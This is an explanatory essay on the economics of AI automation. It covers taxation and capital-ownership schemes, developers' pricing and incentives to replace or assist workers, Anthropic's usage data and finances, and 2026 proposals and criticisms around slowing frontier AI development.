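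Shares have other problems. Nobody knows which companies will earn the profits from AI, so a badly chosen portfolio could miss most of those profits. People might also sell their shares and spend the money. Boix suggests giving each person capital at birth but letting them spend only the returns, and only once they are adults. He prefers this to a basic income, which he thinks would discourage work and schooling and anger voters who have permanent jobs. He would introduce his scheme only if AI created a permanently unemployed class.

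Governments can seize shares too, but seizing millions of personal accounts would probably meet more resistance than freezing a benefit, because it would openly violate the property rights that also protect rich people's shares. A fund that politicians manage for everyone offers less protection, since they could cut its payments as easily as any other benefit. Small shareholders also receive income without any real control. Widespread ownership would make people less poor, but the same few managers could still make the decisions about AI.

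### What to tax

Trammell treats what to tax and what to give people as separate questions. A government could, for instance, tax consumption and use the revenue to buy shares for everyone. The table compares three 20 percent taxes. The worker spends everything she earns, while the owner spends $100,000 and reinvests the rest.

| Tax of 20 percent on | Worker with $50,000 in wages | Owner with $1 million in capital income |
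|---|---|---|
| Wages | $10,000 | $0 |
| Consumption | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Capital income | $0 | $200,000 |

A consumption tax keeps raising money when wages disappear, as long as someone is still spending. Companies can't avoid it by moving their profits abroad, but it barely affects owners who reinvest nearly everything. A tax on capital income reaches those owners, though investors can move capital abroad and may build less. Dorrell cites IMF research on Britain in which a 15 percent tax on capital income reduces household income by more than twice the revenue it raises.

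Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for studying a tax on AI use. AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Under a 10 percent tax, a company that bills a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. Cloud providers could check the number of tokens, and the revenue would go to the country where people use the AI. Irwin and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how to tax companies that run models on their own computers.

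They would also exempt AI that one business buys from another, to avoid discouraging investment. This is a serious limitation, because a company that replaces its accountants with AI would pay no tax on it. The tax could raise some money from consumers, but it would do little to change whether employers choose people or machines.

Taxing business use as well might not replace the lost revenue. Suppose AI that costs 2 percent of GDP replaces workers whose wages came to 5 percent of GDP and were taxed at 30 percent. The government loses revenue worth 1.5 percent of GDP. A 10 percent tax on the AI would raise 0.2 percent of GDP, and making up the whole loss would take a 75 percent tax. The cheaper AI becomes, the less a percentage tax on its price can raise. Most of the gain is the 3 percent of GDP that employers save, which reaches owners as profits or customers as lower prices. Taxes on profits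 and consumption are better suited to collecting part of it.

### Countries that own little AI capital

Those savings help a government only if they stay in the country. Boix expects automation to bring factories back to rich countries, because companies have little reason to produce far from customers once wages hardly matter. Poorer countries would lose exports and jobs, and have less money to compensate people. Their democracies are also more fragile, since five in six of the breakdowns he counts happened in countries with income per person below $5,000.

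In the World Bank paper *Generative AI*, Liu (2024) predicts that employment in finance, computing and professional services will peak earlier and at lower incomes in developing countries than it did in rich ones. Liu calls this "premature de-professionalization". Countries that are slow to adopt AI could end up exporting raw materials, with most people working in farming and low-skilled services. The model leaves out capital, so it can't measure the additional loss from paying foreign owners for AI.

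Who benefits from AI depends largely on whether it is cheap and widely available. In the discussion with Patel, Imas considered whether AI would be like electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the people and companies that used it, or like social media, where platform owners kept much of the profit. If freely available AI models stay only a few months behind the best ones, a country like Nigeria could use AI productively without owning an AI company, and might skip a stage of development, as it did with mobile banking.

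Trammell advises governments outside the AI supply chain to start buying shares in it soon, either through a national fund or by subsidizing their citizens' purchases. If AI makes capital very productive, a small investment could grow quickly. A country that invested 1 percent of its GDP every year for ten years at a 15 percent return would own assets worth about 20 percent of its GDP, assuming GDP stayed the same, earning about 3 percent of GDP a year. At a 5 percent return, they would earn only about 0.6 percent. He would prioritize buying shares over retraining because AI could spread faster than people can learn new jobs, but he wouldn't rely on share purchases alone.

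The poorest countries would find it hardest to save even 1 percent of GDP. Their income would also depend on the United States or China continuing to honor foreigners' shares. A country that supplied neither essential workers nor essential materials would have little leverage if those governments stopped.

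## What AI developers gain by automating work

Buying shares in AI companies pays off only if those companies earn large profits, and competition may prevent that. A developer's profit depends on what customers will pay for a machine's work, and they won't pay more than a person would charge.

### How developers price a machine's work

A law firm that pays a lawyer $25 to review a contract won't pay an AI developer more than $25 for the same review. It will pay less if someone has to check the result:

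highest price = worker's pay for the task − cost of checking and correcting the AI's work

If checking costs $5, a developer without rivals can charge up to $20. If the computing costs $2, the developer keeps $18. But if a second developer offers an equally good system, each can win the other's customers by charging a little less, which pushes the price down close to $2. The law firm and its clients then get most of the saving. Korinek and colleagues assume that competition always lowers the price of a task to what it costs to produce.

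The developer of a better model can keep a margin. If customers spend $5 checking each of its reviews and $9 checking each of a rival's, it can charge $4 more per review. It loses that margin when the rival catches up, which helps explain why developers spend so much on the next model while the current one is still selling.

Developers may already earn more from tasks that people do for high pay. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) measured how often customers chose Opus, a more capable and expensive class of model. Among customers who connect Claude to their own software through an API, the share choosing Opus rose by 2.8 percentage points for every extra $10 in the hourly wage of people who normally do the task. Among paying users of the chat product, it rose by 1.5 points.

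In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that work conversations about tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations typically used about twice as many tokens as those from the lowest-paid third. The pattern is loose, since pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used about one-twentieth as many tokens.

### Why high wages attract developers

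Once competition has made a task cheap, developers have little left to earn from automating it. Pay can rise in the work that people still do, which attracts displaced workers and also developers seeking to automate that work. Some of this automation requires no new invention, because a machine that used to cost more than a worker becomes worth buying once pay rises.

Higher pay also affects what developers try to invent, an effect economists call directed technical change. In a 2002 article with that title, Daron Acemoglu distinguished two incentives. Inventors earn more from technologies whose output is expensive and from technologies that many people can use. When the elasticity of substitution is low, the first incentive is stronger, so research goes toward whatever is scarce.

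What developers gain from automating work has an implication for retraining. Suppose one million people do office work and one million do repairs, each earning $50,000 a year. A developer that automates either kind of work can keep half of the wages it replaces for three years, until rivals catch up, for a total of $75 billion. Software for office work costs $60 billion to develop, so a developer builds it, but nobody builds repair robots yet because they would cost $120 billion.

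Cheap office work then makes the economy richer and raises demand for repairs. The table shows what a developer could earn by automating repairs if a 1 percent increase in their price reduces demand by 0.5 percent.

| Situation | Repair workers | Pay | Total wages per year | Developer's gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI does office work | 1 million | $50,000 | $50 billion | $75 billion |
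| Afterward, if no office workers move | 1 million | $90,000 | $90 billion | $135 billion |
| Afterward, if 200,000 office workers move | 1.2 million | $62,500 | $75 billion | $112.5 billion |

The robots are worth developing if displaced workers can't become repair workers, but not if 200,000 of them move into repair work. Helping people change occupation can therefore delay the automation of the work they move into. The opposite happens if customers respond strongly to prices. If a 1 percent price increase reduced demand by 2 percent, the same movement of workers would raise the developer's gain to about $148 billion.

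In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, slow reallocation of workers raises pay outside cognitive occupations. Robotics companies would then gain more by automating the remaining jobs, but the model doesn't include how they might respond to that incentive.

The best evidence that inventors respond to wages comes from factory machinery. In *Induced Automation*, the economists Dechezleprêtre, Hémous, Olsen and Zanella estimated that a 1 percent increase in low-skilled workers' wages in the countries where machine makers' customers operated led to 2 to 5 percent more automation patents. AI developers might respond differently, because one general model can serve many occupations.

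Falling wages can also slow automation. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo modeled an economy where automation makes labor cheaper relative to capital. Inventors then have less reason to automate and more reason to create new tasks for people, so labor's share of income can stabilize. This happens only if people keep the new tasks long enough to reward whoever invents them.

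### Replacing workers or assisting them

A developer can also sell AI that makes a worker more productive. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argued that researchers, companies and governments each have too much incentive to build machines that imitate people rather than assist them. Workers whom AI assists can bargain for part of the gain because they are still needed, a power they lose if AI replaces them. Assistance can also make new things possible. Brynjolfsson noted that if an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and free time but none of the inventions that came later.

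Replacing workers can be more profitable for the developer than making them more productive. Software that fully replaces an accountant paid $80,000 a year is worth up to that much annually to her employer. If the software instead makes her 30 percent more productive, it is worth about $24,000 a year, and only if her employer can sell the extra work. If she bargains for half of that gain, the employer will pay at most $12,000 for the software.

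While AI is unreliable, developers can earn more from software that assists workers than from software that replaces them. If an accountant costs $80,000 a year and the software that replaces them makes mistakes that cost $70,000 a year, the employer will pay only $10,000 a year for it. A developer can therefore start by selling software that assists the accountant, then earn more by selling software that replaces the accountant once it is reliable enough.

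Taxes increase the advantage of replacing people. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated that the effective tax rate on labor was 25.5 to 33.5 percent, compared with about 5 percent on equipment and software after the 2017 tax reform. Bell and Korinek recommend ending labor's tax disadvantage and using the rules for public research funding to favor AI that assists workers. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson also proposed a government center of AI expertise, which could advise public schools and hospitals on which tools complement their staff. Because governments pay for so much education and health care, their purchases could create a large market for such tools.

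The main objection is that developers of general systems can't easily choose how customers use them. A model that can explain a contract to a lawyer can probably review it without her, and the customer decides which it does. Anthropic's data suggest that developers have some influence. In the June report, Anthropic rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much autonomy users gave Claude. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a product for long programming tasks, than in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of work.

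Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office products, but only a single request in Claude Code. The gap in autonomy persisted when people used the same class of model, so the product's design probably matters. People who want to delegate may also be more likely to choose Claude Code.

The same use of AI can also assist some workers in a company while displacing others. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes a company that decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could search its databases with AI's help. Policymakers designing a subsidy for "assistive" AI would have to decide how to count such cases.

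### Costs that developers and employers don't pay

Companies can profit from automation even when it makes the country as a whole poorer. Suppose an employer pays $100 for an hour of a worker's time, of which $30 goes to the government in tax. An AI system does the same work for $90 plus $4.50 in tax. The employer saves $5.50, but the government loses $25.50 until the worker finds another job. The economy gains if she soon finds equally productive work elsewhere, but if she stays unemployed, it is using $90 worth of computing for work she could have done.

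When a company lays off workers, other businesses lose sales too. If a displaced worker cuts her spending by $40,000 a year and her former employer makes 1 percent of local sales, the employer loses only $400 in annual sales, and its competitors and local shops lose the rest. A company can therefore gain from its own layoffs even though layoffs at other companies reduce its sales.

Employers can also pass the cost of training on to other companies. Neely points out that junior analysts learn to question results by writing and defending database queries. A company that stops hiring junior analysts saves their salaries now and can recruit experienced analysts later, as long as other companies keep training beginners. If most companies do the same, there will be too few experienced people to check the AI's work.

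In June 2026, Anthropic proposed measures including wage insurance, tax incentives, capital accounts and a larger safety net to address economic disruption, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Wage insurance usually pays workers part of the difference between their old and new pay. It would help an accountant who had to take a lower-paying job, but it wouldn't discourage her employer from replacing her unless the employer or developer helped pay for it.

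### How much work people delegate

Anthropic divides conversations into automation, where Claude does a task with little input, and augmentation, where the user works with Claude. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that in November 2025, 52 percent of conversations in Anthropic's chat product were augmentation and 45 percent were automation. By February 2026, augmentation had risen to 53 percent, according to PPC Land.

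Anthropic classified 77 percent of business use through its API as automation in the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index. That share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the drop to how Anthropic classifies workflows. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests, and the index labels each one as a separate task. The drop therefore doesn't show that companies gave work back to people.

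The June report gives no updated overall split, but it finds that Claude wrote more and users took more turns in conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations. Anthropic sees this as a sign that AI is assisting people in the most valuable work. That is plausible for chat, but chat shows less of how people use Claude as more work moves to agents.

These figures don't measure job losses. A programmer who delegates all her coding to AI may keep her job and manage ten projects instead of one. Her employer may also no longer need to hire a second programmer, even if all her conversations with the AI are classified as augmentation.

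Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Neely reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI. One cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90 percent. Only two companies described someone losing a job because the position had been eliminated. Because they are all Anthropic customers, these companies probably use AI more than most firms do.

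Cawley (2026) reports in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* that some of these companies have moved people toward tasks that AI can't yet do. Developers have the most reason to automate those tasks next. Anthropic's workforce shows how quickly this can happen. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even nontechnical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention had become the scarce input, so employees began building tools to monitor the agents.

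Fewer beginners took part in this new work. Entry-level hires fell from nearly 30 percent to 9 percent of Anthropic's technical hires after March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage. Researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing because Anthropic was about to list its shares.

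Developers also support much of the economic research on AI and work. Anthropic's economics team publishes its own studies and, according to its *Economics* page, the company also funds outside research. Anthropic's institute published the 2030 scenarios by Korinek, Charles Jones and their coauthors, who thank Acemoglu, Autor and Restrepo, among others, for comments. Commenting on a draft creates no financial tie, and the paper carries a disclaimer that its views aren't necessarily Anthropic's.

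It is hard to say which way ties to AI developers would bias a study's results. A forecast of mass displacement makes the product look capable, while a mild forecast makes regulation seem less urgent. Outsiders can't check most of the usage data, because only the developer has access to the conversations. Danish wage records and American payrolls are therefore especially valuable, since no AI developer produces them.

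### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a November securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its operating loss was $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares.

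The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. But revenue was growing by 47 percent a quarter. At that pace, it would reach about $79 billion a quarter within a year, although growth had slowed from 144 percent the quarter before.

A company with these commitments needs a very large market. Employees' pay and benefits make up about half of American national income, roughly 25 times software's share of GDP. A developer that competes for wages as well as software budgets therefore has far more to gain. Anthropic could earn some of that money by assisting workers, but its commitments make it costly to turn away customers who want to replace workers.

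These commitments also affect what developers charge for AI. While computing is scarce, developers can charge enough to cover their expensive computing contracts. If they have already paid for more computing than customers want, each will accept any price above the cost of running the machines. Workers would then compete with AI sold for less than it cost to build.

### Attempts to slow down

In July 2026, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatories. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of such research.

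These employees have influence because developers compete to hire them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says the company asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies then often take more interest in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it can counteract commercial pressure. But if AI learns to do the research, developers will depend less on these employees, who will lose the influence that comes from being able to work elsewhere.

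Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. In November, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. It would also impose a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to cost much.

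Critics doubt that a company can restrain itself in this way. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his financial interests, and notes that the moral concerns didn't lead him to delay the share listing. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead the field pushes other companies to race too.

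Others suspect that developers want rules that protect them from competitors. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Testing and audits could keep out small rivals who can't afford them, which would help the largest developers keep their prices high. The waiting period could have the opposite effect by giving companies behind the leaders time to catch up.

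Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. The suspicion that a company is seeking protection fits OpenAI's proposed rules better. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that those rules specify how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure risk.

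Coordination between developers also creates a legal problem. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Subscribers want better AI sooner, while workers might benefit from more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

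These proposals mainly address the danger of losing control of AI, and any help for workers would be a side effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, estimates that a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months if it applied to every improvement in AI models from January 2027. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks if the company maintained it throughout. Both delays are shorter than the eight months that Americans surveyed by Korinek and colleagues expected it would take a displaced worker to find a job in a new occupation.
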